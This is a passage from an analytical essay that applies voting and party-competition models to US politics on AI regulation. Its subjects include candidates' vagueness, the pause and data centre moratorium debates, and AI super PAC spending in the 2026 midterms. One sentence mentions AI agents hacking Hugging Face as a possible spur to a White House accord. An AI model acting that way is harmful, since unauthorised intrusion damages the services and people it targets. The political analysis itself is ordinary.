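If voters dislike risk, the result reverses. All three prefer a guaranteed 6 to a gamble that averages 6, so the clear candidate wins every vote. Shepsle's argument therefore holds only if a majority of voters are willing to gamble. In practice, these are people who feel strongly about getting exactly what they want.

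That doesn't describe American opinion on AI very well. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, more than half of respondents appeared to like mandatory standards best, so they have nothing to gain from a candidate who might deliver either no rules or a halt. A candidate who clearly backed standards should beat one who hinted at both extremes. Being vague about how strict the standards would be is safer, because every likely outcome is then a form of the policy that most people want.

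Experiments suggest that vagueness can help candidates for other reasons. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling reported in 2009, some candidates took an exact position and others gave only a range. Vagueness didn't put voters off, and it sometimes attracted them. People who didn't mind risk, or who were unsure of their own views, tended to like vague candidates. When the candidates had party labels, voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them, but they didn't assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party.

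This explanation fits AI better than Shepsle's account of risk-seeking voters. A candidate who says only that AI must be safe lets each supporter assume the details they prefer. In a real campaign, though, opponents can suggest less appealing details.

If an issue matters little to most voters, a clear position on it wins few votes but can still antagonise the minority who care intensely or the donors who pay for campaigns. A politician may also not want to commit to a position on a technology that changes every few months.

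### What Democratic leaders have said

Before the midterms, reporters asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, only one answered directly. About half didn't reply, including former vice president Kamala Harris, Governor Gavin Newsom and former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg. None endorsed a halt, and almost none criticised the idea.

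Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticism. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked, then talked about the country's energy needs. Even the possible candidates on the left were careful. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her work on the data centre moratorium and declined to comment on halting the technology. Representative Ro Khanna of California said AI must develop in line with principles set out by the Pope.

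The same people were much more specific about data centres. Khanna wanted a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said communities that don't want data centres shouldn't have them, and Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker cited a bill to make data centres cover their own energy costs. Voters have firmer views on data centres than on frontier AI, so politicians have more to gain from taking a clear position on them.

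The politicians may have stayed silent for reasons other than strategy. Press offices ignore reporters for many reasons, and some of these politicians may not have decided. Sanders's wording was also awkward to answer, since hardly anyone would defend machines that humans can't control, but a "yes" would have committed them to a policy with no details. Newsom had already signed California's AI safety law, so silence about a pause didn't necessarily mean silence about AI in general. Still, the pattern of answers is what one would expect if the candidates saw danger in both endorsing and attacking a popular idea. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, guessed that they were waiting for the midterm results.

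Democrats in Congress were not much clearer. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*, published less than three months before the midterms, criticized the party for having no general position on AI, although it was fairly united on taxes and health care. When asked in May to name even one small thing Democrats would do differently if they controlled Congress, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said they would hold hearings.

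When Republicans tried again in December 2025 to preempt state AI laws, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoided the question, saying that the matter "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". Days later, Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, published a poll of 2,257 likely voters. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI Rules* reported that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Jeffries and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer to block the Republican effort. The poll also asked how voters would react if a Democrat in Congress backed preemption. Among Democrats 61% answered that it would make them less likely to support that politician, as did 68% of independents.

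Those numbers greatly exaggerate the danger of Jeffries's answer, because "less likely to support" questions mention only one fact about a politician and so push *w* up to 1. In a real election, the same voters would also be thinking about prices, corruption and Trump. Jeffries could reasonably expect to lose very few votes by waiting, at least as long as no opponent made preemption a campaign issue.

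### When a rival raises the issue

A party can safely stay silent on AI only while other politicians do too. The political scientists Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt call a party an "issue entrepreneur" if it promotes a neglected issue and takes a position on it far from the mainstream. They studied European parties that did this with European integration and immigration. Such parties were usually outsiders that had little to protect because they were losing on the existing issues. The most promising issues for them cut across the left-right divide, because large parties can't respond without upsetting some of their own supporters.

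In the two-issue example, Party A, the outsider, loses the voter when AI has a tenth of the weight and wins the voter when AI has half, even though neither party changes its policies. Party A should therefore talk about AI at every opportunity, while Party B should steer the discussion to the other issue.

In the American two-party system, the issue entrepreneurs have mostly been individual politicians. Sanders was the first member of Congress to back a data centre moratorium, in late 2025, and most of the Democrats whom Axios asked about it rejected the idea. Less than a year later, Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium, and Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, supported a conditional one. By August, candidates in both parties were running advertisements that accused their opponents of ignoring local concerns,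 according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Once candidates campaign this way, opponents who take no position can be attacked for it.

Sanders was only partly responsible, since opposition to data centres was already rising and both parties had welcomed the industry. But the episode fits the theory quite well, because the issue split supporters of both parties and those who had championed data centres were slow to react.

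Carlson worried that Republicans might repeat the tactic in 2028. He said that if Vice President JD Vance became the first major presidential candidate after Ocasio-Cortez to endorse a data centre moratorium, everyone who followed would look "slow to the punch". Vance would have to explain away the Trump administration's enthusiasm for data centres, but an early promise could still embarrass Democrats who had said nothing.

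Campaigning for a pause on frontier AI would be riskier for a political entrepreneur, because making an issue weigh more in the vote helps whichever party is closer to the voters on it. A candidate who campaigned for a pause would probably gain from the extra attention against an opponent who wanted no rules. But if the opponent responded by proposing mandatory standards, which most voters seem to prefer to a pause, the attention would help the opponent.

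## Activists, primaries and campaign money

A candidate who wanted only to win would drop the call for a pause as soon as an opponent offered mandatory standards. Some politicians would keep it because they care about the policy itself, as do many of the activists, donors and primary voters who help elect them. A party that depends on such people may stop short of the median voter's position even when it knows roughly where that is.

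### Why policy-motivated parties stay apart

The American economist Donald Wittman and the political scientist Randall Calvert worked out how far short in the 1970s and 1980s. They assumed that a party cares which policy results, whoever carries it out. As Rodríguez and Zambrano (2021) explain in *Monotone Comparative Statics in the Calvert-Wittman Model*, such a party chooses its position to get the highest value of:

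*P* × (value of its own policy) + (1 − *P*) × (value of the rival's policy)

*P* is the party's chance of winning. A step towards the middle raises *P* but makes victory worth less.

Caring about policy doesn't by itself keep parties apart. Suppose that, on a 0 to 10 scale of strictness, a lax party prefers 2, a strict party prefers 10, and both know that the median voter prefers 6. If the strict party stands at 8, the lax party can win by taking 4.1, which is slightly closer to 6. The strict party would rather move to 7.8 and win than lose and have 4.1 become policy. Each keeps moving slightly closer to 6 than the other until both are there, just as if they cared only about office.

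When parties are unsure where the median voter stands, they never settle on the same position, as Duggan (2004) shows in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*. If both stood at 6, the lax party could shift to 5.9. Policy would still be 6 if it lost and slightly closer to what it wants if it won, so the shift is worth making as long as the party has some chance of winning.

Now suppose the median is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 8, and each party's loss grows in proportion to the distance between the final policy and its ideal point. The strict party stands at 8. The lax party wins if the median is below the midpoint between the two parties' positions.

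| Lax party's position | Halfway point | Its chance of winning | Average distance from its ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 25% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 37.5% | 4.125 |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 4 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 62.5% | 4.125 |
| 6 | 7 | 75% | 4.5 |

The lax party does best at 4 wherever the strict party stands within the range. If the strict party is at *r*, a position of *x* cuts the lax party's average loss by *P* × (*r* − *x*), compared with certain defeat. Here *P* is ((*x* + *r*)/2 − 4)/4, so the reduction is (*x* + *r* − 8)(*r* − *x*)/8, which is largest when *x* is 4. By the same reasoning, the strict party does best at 8. The gap between them is 4 points, the width of the range in which the median might lie. If better polls narrowed that range to one point, from 5.5 to 6.5, the parties would move to its two ends and the gap would shrink to 1.

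Other assumptions give smaller gaps. If losses grow with the square of the distance, so that very bad policies weigh more heavily, the same two parties settle at about 4.7 and 7.3. They also move closer if they value office for its own sake. If losses are proportional to distance and victory is worth as much as one point of policy, they would stand at 4.5 and 7.5. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2009), in *The Case for Responsible Parties*, proved more generally that once platforms differ, the gap grows with the parties' disagreement and with uncertainty about the median, and shrinks as the rewards of office increase. Wittman (1983), in *Candidate Motivation*, argued that the studies of the time fitted candidates with mixed motives better than candidates who seek only office, as Downs assumed.

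All this assumes that policy positions lie on a single scale. Duggan and Fey (2004) found in *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates* that when policy has three or more dimensions, there is almost never a pair of positions that neither candidate wants to leave.

Parties have good reason to be unsure what voters will want on AI. Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative that pollsters offer, and a serious accident could shift most voters at once after a party has published its programme but before election day. Bernhardt and colleagues predict wider gaps between party platforms under such conditions, when polls are imprecise or campaigns are long. They also found that a moderate gap is good for voters, who can pick the better option once they know what they want. Still, more than half of Americans seem to like mandatory standards best, so most of the uncertainty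 is about how strict those standards should be. The model therefore suggests that one party would favour safety plans and the other licences, rather than one favouring no rules and the other a pause.

In the table, if the lax party takes its ideal position, 2, it wins so rarely that the average policy is 6.5. If it moved to 4, the average would be 6, which is closer to its ideal. *Polarization and Pandering in Common Interest Elections* concludes that, in the standard model, donors, activists and primary voters should encourage moderation because extremism helps the other side win. Activists and donors don't always do so, and one explanation is that voters often fail to notice extremism.

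### Groups that choose the nominees

American parties choose most of their candidates in primaries, held some months before the general election. In Downs's theory, politicians who want office run the parties, but Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2011) argue in *A Theory of Political Parties* that interest groups and activists do. McCarty and Schickler (2018) describe the successful politician in this second theory as a reliable agent of the groups that make up the party.

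Bawn and colleagues explain their idea with a story about a country without parties. Shepherds want a tariff on wool, teachers want new schools, and clergy and coffee growers have other demands. The shepherds or the teachers might well win alone, but a candidate backed by several groups has an even better chance, so all four groups agree on one who will give each of them something. The candidate talks about growth and defence, wins easily, and raises the price of wool with a tariff. Voters dislike expensive clothes but don't follow tariff policy. Bawn and colleagues call the area voters don't follow the "electoral blind spot", and they think parties try to keep it as large as possible.

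Groups get the most for their effort at the nomination stage, for several reasons. Lobbying a sitting politician is frustrating because a group can see votes and speeches but not whether the politician is working for its cause behind closed doors. It is safer to install someone who already agrees. Before a primary, several hopefuls are competing for money and volunteers, so the group can choose among them. Few people vote, journalists pay less attention, and all the candidates have the same party label, which leaves voters open to persuasion. A modest sum can therefore go a long way. (Bawn and colleagues admit that decisive tests of their theory are hard to find.)

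The AI Policy Institute's survey gives little sign that primary voters will push the parties apart on AI, since supporters of both parties prefer standards to a temporary ban by a wide margin. If primary voters resemble their party's other supporters, a nominee in either party does not need to go further than standards. Primary voters tend to be more engaged, so they may differ, but organised groups look like a stronger source of pressure.

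### What a donor can buy

Money lets a group influence candidates it didn't choose. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman built the standard model of how this works. In Grossman and Helpman's (1994) *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, parties have fixed positions on some issues, such as abortion, and are flexible on others. Informed voters compare the parties' policies. Impressionable voters don't, and campaign spending can win them over. If a fraction *a* of voters are impressionable, a party's share of the vote is:

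(1 − *a*) × (its share of informed voters) + *a* × (its share of impressionable voters)

A donor offers a party money on condition that it adopts a position the donor likes. This influence gets more expensive as more voters learn where the parties stand. Suppose 40% of voters are impressionable and the other 60% are informed. If the party moves one point away from what informed voters want, it loses 3 percentage points among them, or 1.8 points of the whole vote. To make up the loss, the donor has to pay for enough advertising to win 4.5 points among impressionable voters. If only 20% of voters were impressionable, the party would lose 2.4 points of the whole vote, and the advertising would have to win 12 points among impressionable voters.

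In *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, a summary of their earlier work, Grossman and Helpman (2000) write that interest groups typically give to both parties and rarely give more than the minimum needed for influence. The money then wins back roughly as many votes as a party loses by taking the donor's unpopular position, so a donor can change a party's position without changing which party wins.

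AI suits this kind of bargain. The Democrats had no general position on it in 2026, so many candidates were flexible, and because AI decides so few votes, candidates have plenty of room to please donors. Rappaport (1999) modelled candidates who care about policy as well as office and found the same conflict, in which contributions pull candidates away from the centre and the expected median voter pulls them back.

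### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections came through two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Each network has an arm for each party, as the theory predicts. The totals below come from a syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried the week of the November election. The Public First total is the group's own figure.

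| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light federal rules that override state laws | stricter regulation |
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Winners among the candidates it backed for Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future started in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. All four have money in AI companies or work for one, and would gain from lighter rules that are the same in every state.

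Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money didn't go to elections. Some of Public First's donors worry about AI safety, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it already spends heavily on safety and would lose less than its rivals from a law that made every company do so.

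Both networks promote AI, and neither is campaigning for a halt. They disagree about whether policy should stay close to voluntary commitments or move to mandatory standards. Sanders and his allies have no comparable fund and have to rely on public opinion and volunteers. Any effect campaign money has on candidates' AI positions is within the lax half of the scale.

### The Bores primary

The two networks spent the most on the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Using federal records, Sledge found that the networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42% of their total spending on primaries.

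Bores lost, although his side spent nearly twice as much. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, is a Democrat with similar views who also campaigned on AI safety. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the district's Democrats think of AI regulation.

The spending may still have worked by frightening other candidates. Grossman and Helpman note that a group can threaten to fund a politician's opponent as well as promise gifts. That June, party strategists were advising Democrats not to antagonise AI groups, according to a Financial Times report covered in Wilkins (2026), *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative told the Financial Times that the prospect of $20 million in hostile spending had a "chilling effect", and that many candidates would find it easier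 to say nothing. This may be another reason so many leading Democrats have stayed silent.

The threat seems to have weakened quickly. After the primary, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million. In mid-October Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. After the election, Jacquez thought members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of AI money.

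### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 41 winners out of 48 candidates, compared with Public First's 10 out of 17, but a donor can get a high win rate just by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. A group that supported 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with an even chance would expect 42 winners even if it changed no votes. Leading the Future gave money to plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI.

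The technology writer Molly White separates safe seats from competitive ones, which she defines as races that forecasters rate a toss-up or leaning to one side. In White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, published the morning after the election, she counted 12 competitive races with a result. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them. They spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

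Those figures mostly reflect cryptocurrency spending. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio, while by the amounts White lists, AI groups accounted for only about $7 million of the money spent on the losing side. White also counts all the AI groups as one side, even though a win for Public First could be a defeat for Leading the Future. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, so those races were not much of a test of AI money.

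In primaries too, crypto and AI groups look less successful when measured by money than by seats. White's tracker, *Election results*, covers their spending in the primaries for 88 seats. They got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of their money, $37.6 million out of $133.8 million, went to losing sides, because they spent much more where they had real opponents.

Even a proper count of competitive races would miss the influence that Grossman and Helpman describe, which affects policies more than election results. Measuring it would require comparing what candidates said or did about AI before and after they received the money. The few cases on record suggest that donors can't rely on the candidates they fund to support their positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and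 Donalds then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

Opponents of regulation need fewer reliable allies than supporters do, though. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators can block a safety law and leave the country with voluntary commitments. To pass one, supporters need a majority of the House, 60 senators and usually the president. If both sides spent the same amount, the less restrictive policy would therefore have the advantage.

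### Does calling for a pause help the moderates?

Activists without much money can still try to change the debate. Social scientists call it a "radical flank effect" when an extreme demand makes a moderate version of the same cause look reasonable. Many pause advocates similarly hope their campaign will widen the range of ideas that politicians consider respectable (the Overton window). They also hope to have a policy ready if a near disaster changes the public mood.

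Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks they will do the opposite. His *Press Play To Continue* responded to the data centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a week earlier, in March 2026. He argued that a radical flank helps only if moderates share its aims and want gentler means, and he could see no such moderates. Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, both Democrats, rejected the moratorium outright within hours. Leicht predicted that other politicians would find condemning the pause an easy way to show that their own proposals weren't hostile to growth.

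He also doubted that a partial pause is better than none. A climate campaigner can welcome almost any cut in emissions, but a pause in the United States alone might send chips, investors and researchers abroad, possibly to a country that democratic voters can't influence. An international treaty could prevent that, but politicians in a hurry would probably pass the domestic part and leave the treaty for later. Moderates who borrowed from the movement would also adopt its popular worries about jobs and drop the less familiar ones about catastrophe.

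Leicht would prefer to start with transparency and incident reporting, then create a supervised market for independent auditors, and then pass narrow laws to fix any problems the auditors find. This amounts to support for mandatory standards, a position towards the mild end of the range. He accepts that some overreaching proposals are useful for contrast, but thinks this one is too harmful and too closely tied to the political fringes.

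Events since then have gone against part of Leicht's argument. Milder versions of the data centre moratorium came from New York Governor Kathy Hochul and from candidates in both parties. When reporters asked possible presidential candidates about stopping AI development, hardly any condemned the idea. But moderates mostly took up the movement's concerns about electricity bills and local communities, much as he feared.

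It is harder to tell whether pause advocates have helped mandatory standards. The White House accord, which includes external auditors, came a week after Sanders and Casar proposed their ban and two months after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, and either event could explain it equally well. A survey could test the contrast effect by showing a pause proposal to a random half of respondents, then asking all of them about standards.

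The simple spatial model doesn't support the advocates' case here, because adding an extreme option doesn't change anyone's ideal point. The AI Policy Institute's finding that a temporary ban beats no regulation gives them a better argument, because it means a company or party that refuses all rules risks losing to a much stricter policy. If pause advocates make that risk believable, their opponents have a reason to accept standards. The threat works only if someone who could win might carry it out, and no leading presidential contender has yet offered to.

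### Pressure on presidential candidates

Some people who fear AI think the presidential primaries are the place to find a candidate who shares their concern. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd (2026) argues that both parties' nominees will sound cautious about AI by the general election because most voters want that, so voters will struggle to tell who means it. Herd sees more of a choice in the primaries, where candidates will care about AI to different degrees and neither party will have a sitting president on the ballot. Herd also thinks a president could slow AI development without Congress, which would avoid the need for 60 votes in the Senate.

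Commenters replied that AI decides hardly any votes, and that the economy, foreign policy and Trump will decide the primaries. Herd accepted that this was true for now, but argued that AI could matter more after a few bad incidents. Voters' worries are so scattered that only 7% named immigration as their top issue in one poll the commenters discussed, and AI could reach a similar level. That might be enough to affect what candidates say and whom they hire. If party elites settle the nomination early, Herd would try to persuade them.

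In Bawn and colleagues' theory, organised groups matter most when voters aren't watching, so low salience is a weaker objection than it seems. But voters watch presidential primaries more closely than other primaries. The $21 million that made AI money so visible in one House district would buy much less attention in a national contest, where AI groups would be competing with every other interest in the party. AI groups probably have more influence in 2027, while candidates are still choosing advisers and many have yet to take a position on AI.

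## How a party's breadth and the number of parties affect its position

Activists and donors put pressure on politicians who already disagree with one another. In 2026 the Democrats included Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence, and John Fetterman, who rejected even a halt to building data centres. The models described so far place the whole party at a single point. A fuller description includes both the party's centre, which is the average position of its politicians and supporters, and its breadth, which is how widely they spread around that average.

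Breadth affects whom a party appeals to, even if its centre stays put. Liu and Lin (2026), in *A Dynamic Model of Party Differentiation under Electoral Competition*, assume that a voter's chance of accepting a party is an average over the positions inside it. Suppose that on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, a voter always accepts a politician at their own position. The chance falls to 80% for a politician 1 point away, 41% at 2 points and 14% at 3 points. If a pause lies at 8, three parties would appeal to three voters as follows:

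| | Voter at 3 | Voter at 6 | Voter at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive party, everyone at 6 | 14% | 100% | 14% |
| Broad party, half at 4 and half at 8 | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| The same party after everyone commits to a pause | under 1% | 41% | 80% |

The first two parties have the same centre. The broad party reaches voters at both ends, but voters in the middle are less sure of it. If it commits to a pause, it doubles its appeal to the strict voter but loses almost all its appeal to the lax voter.

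Breadth is different from party discipline, which is how reliably a party's legislators vote the way their leaders want. A cohesive party hardly needs whips to vote together, but whips in the House of Commons can also make a divided party vote together while its MPs still disagree.

### Catch-all parties and niche parties

In 1966 the political scientist Otto Kirchheimer called broad parties "catch-all parties". Western Europe's mass parties had each served a particular class or church, but he thought they were shedding most of their ideology, giving leaders more freedom from ordinary members, and courting voters and interest groups of nearly every kind.

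A broad party has good reason to stay near the centre. Its politicians on each wing already attract some of the voters there, so it gains little by moving towards one wing and upsets supporters on the other. Its range of views also makes it struggle to commit to a contested policy such as a pause. The leaders would have to overrule colleagues who prefer voluntary commitments, and candidates in districts that depend on the AI industry might disown the policy. The leaders can avoid these disputes by promising "guardrails" instead.

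Niche parties are usually smaller and more cohesive. The political scientist Bonnie Meguid uses the term for parties that refuse to compete on the established issues and promote new ones that cut across existing party lines, as green and anti-immigration parties have done. If nearly everyone in a party agrees, it can commit to a demanding policy without splitting. But many of its supporters joined because of that policy and may leave if the party softens it.

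James Adams, Michael Clark, Lawrence Ezrow and Garrett Glasgow tested this in 2006, using elections in eight western European democracies between 1976 and 1998. They counted communist, green and extreme nationalist parties as niche. Mainstream parties tended to shift when public opinion shifted, but the researchers found no evidence that niche parties did. Niche parties systematically lost votes when they moderated their positions, but mainstream parties did not.

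Ezrow (2008), in *On the inverse relationship between votes and proximity for niche parties*, compared parties with one another rather than over time. In 12 western European countries between 1984 and 1998, niche parties far from the centre of public opinion won more support than moderate niche parties. Among mainstream parties, those with radical positions had less support.

Both studies support the idea that cohesive parties lose support when they moderate, but only indirectly, because they sorted parties by type and didn't measure how far each party's politicians disagreed. Even a green party can be divided, as Germany's Greens were for much of the 1980s, when "realists" feuded with "fundamentalists". The studies also looked at general left-right positions, so their results may not apply to AI policy. A green party that moderated its climate policy might lose its core supporters, but few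 people have joined a green party because of AI, so it could probably change its AI policy without losing many of them.

### When a small party raises an issue

A niche party's success also depends on how large parties react. Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, argued that they can change how much an issue matters to voters and which party owns it, as well as their own positions. They have three options:

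| Large party's response | Salience of the issue | Ownership | Small party's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss it by saying nothing | falls | no change | falls |
| Adopt a similar position | rises | moves towards the large party | falls |
| Oppose it openly | rises | small party's hold strengthens | rises |

A large party can therefore help a small party by opposing it, and may do so on purpose. Meguid's main example is France in the 1980s, where the Socialists attacked the National Front over immigration. That kept the issue in the news and helped the Front take votes from the mainstream right. In the standard spatial model, by contrast, a small party mainly has to worry about the parties next to it on the scale.

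Meguid tested the theory on the votes of green and radical right parties in 17 western European countries from 1970 to 2000. It explained their results better than theories based on electoral institutions or social conditions. Meguid (2009), *An Analysis of Niche Party Fortunes in Western Europe*, gives an example of the cases those other theories have trouble explaining. Germany's Greens reached 8.3% of the vote and competed for third place, while green politics fared very differently in Denmark, where people cared just as much about the environment.

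*The strategies of party competition*, a later typology, applies the same three responses to contests between two parties of any size. The responses also fit rivalries within a party. The possible Democratic presidential candidates who wouldn't answer questions about Sanders's call to halt AI in 2026 were dismissing it. Proposing mandatory standards instead would have been a partial adoption.

### Voters who accept any party close enough

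Downs's voters compare the parties and choose the closer one. Yang, Abrams and colleagues (2020), in *Why are U.S. Parties So Polarized?*, assumed instead that people "satisfice", or settle for whatever is good enough. Voters form a bell curve along the left-right scale. The chance that a voter finds a party satisfactory falls with distance, and it falls more slowly for a more inclusive party. A voter who is satisfied with neither party stays at home, and one who is satisfied with both picks at random. Of the voters at any point on the scale, a party therefore wins:

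(share satisfied with this party only) + ½ × (share satisfied with both)

Adding this up over the whole scale gives the party's total vote. Each party then moves in whichever direction gains it votes, and moves faster when the gain is larger.

Let σ be the parties' inclusiveness, measured in standard deviations of the voters' positions. If both parties have the same σ and it is above about 0.807, they meet at the centre, as in Downs's model. Below that, they settle on opposite sides of the centre, each at a distance *d* given by:

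*d*² = σ² × (σ² + 1)/(σ² + 2) × ln[(σ² + 1)³ / (4σ⁴(σ² + 2))]

| Inclusiveness (σ) | Each party's distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 |

The parties move apart to win voters who would otherwise abstain. When σ is 0.5 and both parties stand at the centre, each wins about 28% of the electorate and 44% abstain. When they stand 0.42 on either side of the centre, each wins about 33% and abstention falls to a third. More inclusive parties lose few voters on the wings, so they have no reason to leave the centre.

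Yang and colleagues conclude that less inclusive parties are more polarised, but their formula supports this only until σ falls to about 0.47, where the distance between the parties peaks. Very narrow parties hardly compete for the same voters even when they are close together, so both can move back towards the middle, where most voters are. Even at the peak, the parties are less than one standard deviation apart, so low inclusiveness alone can't push two evenly matched parties to opposite ends of the scale.

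The researchers compared the model with the US Congress from 1861 to 2015. They used legislators' voting records to place each party at its members' average position, and measured its inclusiveness by how widely members were spread around that average. The model's predicted gap between the parties correlated with the actual gap at 0.75. The predictions were noticeably off around the two world wars and after the Republicans' recent move to the right.

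That is a good fit for such a simple model, though Yang and colleagues chose three of its parameters to match the data. Voting records also don't separate a party's breadth from its discipline. If leaders became better at making members vote together, the party would look more cohesive and further from its rival even if nobody had changed their mind. A separate check avoids this problem. The researchers used surveys of 55,674 Americans between 1972 and 2012 to estimate how far liberals or conservatives could be from people's own views and still be seen favourably. The parties in Congress were further apart in years when people were less tolerant, with a correlation of −0.58.

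Both trends could still have a common cause, such as the realignment of the South, which the model leaves out. *An affinity based opinion dynamics model for the evolving pattern of political polarization* (2025) adds that a later extension of the model captures the overall trend towards polarisation but can't explain why the parties' distributions have sometimes moved in waves.

### Parties as spreads of opinion

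In Yang and colleagues' model, one number stands for both a party's internal spread and voters' tolerance of it. Liu and Lin separate the two. Each of their parties is a whole distribution of positions, and a steady force keeps it from shrinking to a point. That force represents factions, new candidates and local control over nominations. A voter chooses at random among the parties they accept and stays at home if there are none. Each party tries to get the highest value of:

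(1 − θ) × (share of the whole electorate that votes for it) + θ × (share of seats)

The party also benefits somewhat from internal spread. When θ is 0, it wants as many votes as possible, and when θ is 1, it cares only about its share of seats.

Liu and Lin start with every party spread evenly around the centre, push them slightly apart and check whether the gap grows. It grows if the electoral reward for being different outweighs the force that keeps each party broad. With two parties and proportional representation, which gives each party seats in line with its votes, the feedback that drives them apart has a weight of (1 − θ)/2. This weight is ½ when parties want only votes (θ = 0), ¼ when θ is 0.5, and zero when parties want only seats (θ = 1).

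Suppose two parties are level and one of them wins over another voter. If that voter would otherwise have stayed at home, the party gains a whole vote. If the voter already accepted the rival, they now accept both parties and choose at random, so on average the party gains half a vote and the rival loses half. For a party that wants as many votes as possible, winning over a voter is therefore worth twice as much if the rival doesn't reach that voter. When the rival moves towards stricter policies, it reaches fewer voters at the lax end, which gives the first party a reason to move towards laxer policies.

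A party that cares only about its share of seats needs to get ahead of its rival. Its lead grows by one vote in both cases, so it gains nothing extra by moving to where its rival is weak.

This balance breaks down with three parties. A party with a third of the vote that brings one new person to the polls gains a vote, but total turnout also rises by one. To keep its old share, it would have needed a third of a vote anyway, so its real gain is two thirds. The table shows the same calculation for each case:

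| The new supporter already accepts | Two parties, counting votes | Two parties, counting seat share | Three parties, counting seat share |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1 | ½ | ⅔ |
| one rival | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| two rivals | n/a | n/a | ⅓ |

When three parties compete, even a party that only wants to win seats does better where it has fewer competitors, so crowding at the centre can push parties outwards.

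The parties move apart only if voters' tolerance is below a certain level, which the next table gives in standard deviations of the voters' positions. In the last two columns, the force that keeps parties broad is a quarter of its usual strength for narrow parties and twice its usual strength for broad ones.

| Number of parties | Counting votes | Counting seats | Counting seats, narrow parties | Counting seats, broad parties |
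|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | never | never | never |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Having more parties widens the zone in which they separate, and greater breadth narrows it. For parties that want seats, the number of parties matters more than breadth over the range that Liu and Lin tried. Going from three parties to five raises the threshold by 0.17, while an eightfold increase in the force behind breadth lowers it by 0.06 to 0.09.

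Parties that move apart still remain broad. In one simulation, two vote-seeking parties settled about 0.75 standard deviations apart and still overlapped a good deal, while turnout rose from 64% to 71%. But in these simulations the same force pushes every party towards breadth, so they don't show what happens when a broad party faces a cohesive one.

Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast in their model. Two parties that want the largest share of the vote meet at the median, but adding even a very small third party drives them apart, because it can win voters whom the large parties have moved away from.

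### How electoral rules change the pull

The number of serious parties depends partly on the electoral system, which also affects parties' positions directly. In *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems*, Cox (1990) found that parties are pulled more strongly to the centre when each district elects fewer members. If voters can't give several votes to one candidate, the pull is also stronger when each voter has more votes and when voters must use all of them.

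In *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, Myerson (1999) explains Cox's reasoning with a choice between two policies. If each person has one vote and there are *K* equally serious candidates, all of them can safely ignore any group smaller than 1/*K* of the electorate. This threshold is half of the voters with two candidates and a fifth with five.

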